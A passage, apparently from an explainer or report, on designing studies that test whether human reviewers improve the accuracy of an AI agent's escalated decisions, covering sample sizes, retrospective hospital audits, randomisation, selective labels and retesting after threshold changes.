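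The saved answers then help to explain the result. A gain near zero could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that they correct many mistakes but change as many right answers to wrong ones. Reviewers who approve everything may need more time or fewer cases, while those who introduce as many mistakes as they correct may need to override less often. On the 111 cases Sonnet 5 escalated, a reviewer who corrected 20 of its 50 mistakes would reduce the total number of errors only by making fewer than 20 of its 61 right answers wrong.

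The number of cases needed depends on how much review helps. Suppose the agent is right on 55% of the escalated cases, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, a few dozen cases in each group are enough. If they are right 65% of the time, each group needs about 370 cases, which means running about 2,500 audits at Sonnet 5's escalation rate. Detecting an advantage as small as the fact-checkers' 3.5 points would take about 3,100 cases in each group, or more than 20,000 audits. Many organisations could therefore quickly detect a large benefit from review but not a small one.

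In a retrospective audit, the verdict doesn't change what happened to the patient, so a hospital can have clinicians review every escalated case and score both their answer and the agent's saved answer against the same facts. Comparing two answers to the same case usually takes fewer cases than comparing two groups.

Random assignment matters more when the decision changes the outcome. If a clinician overrules an agent and treats a patient, nobody can observe how that patient would have done without treatment. But the hospital can compare patients whose cases were randomly sent to review with similar patients whose cases weren't. It would have to leave out cases where skipping review is too dangerous, so the result wouldn't apply to those.

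Randomisation alone doesn't remove the problem of selective labels. An employer would still have to investigate a random sample of the expense claims it refuses, as well as of those it pays. Someone other than the reviewers should establish the right answers, because reviewers would tend to agree with themselves.

A small random sample of the agent's confident cases is also worth sending to review. This would show how many mistakes get past the threshold, as 43 of Sonnet 5's did, and would provide the reviewer data needed for learning to defer. Spreading these cases across reviewers and times of day would keep one tired clinician's late-morning cases from distorting the result.

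Chatrath and colleagues require a new test whenever the agent changes in a way that could affect its answers. Changing the threshold is also a reason to measure review accuracy again, even if the agent and the reviewers stay the same. If a hospital lowers the threshold to save money, its clinicians will see only the cases on which the agent is least confident, and they may be less accurate on those than on the wider set they saw before.
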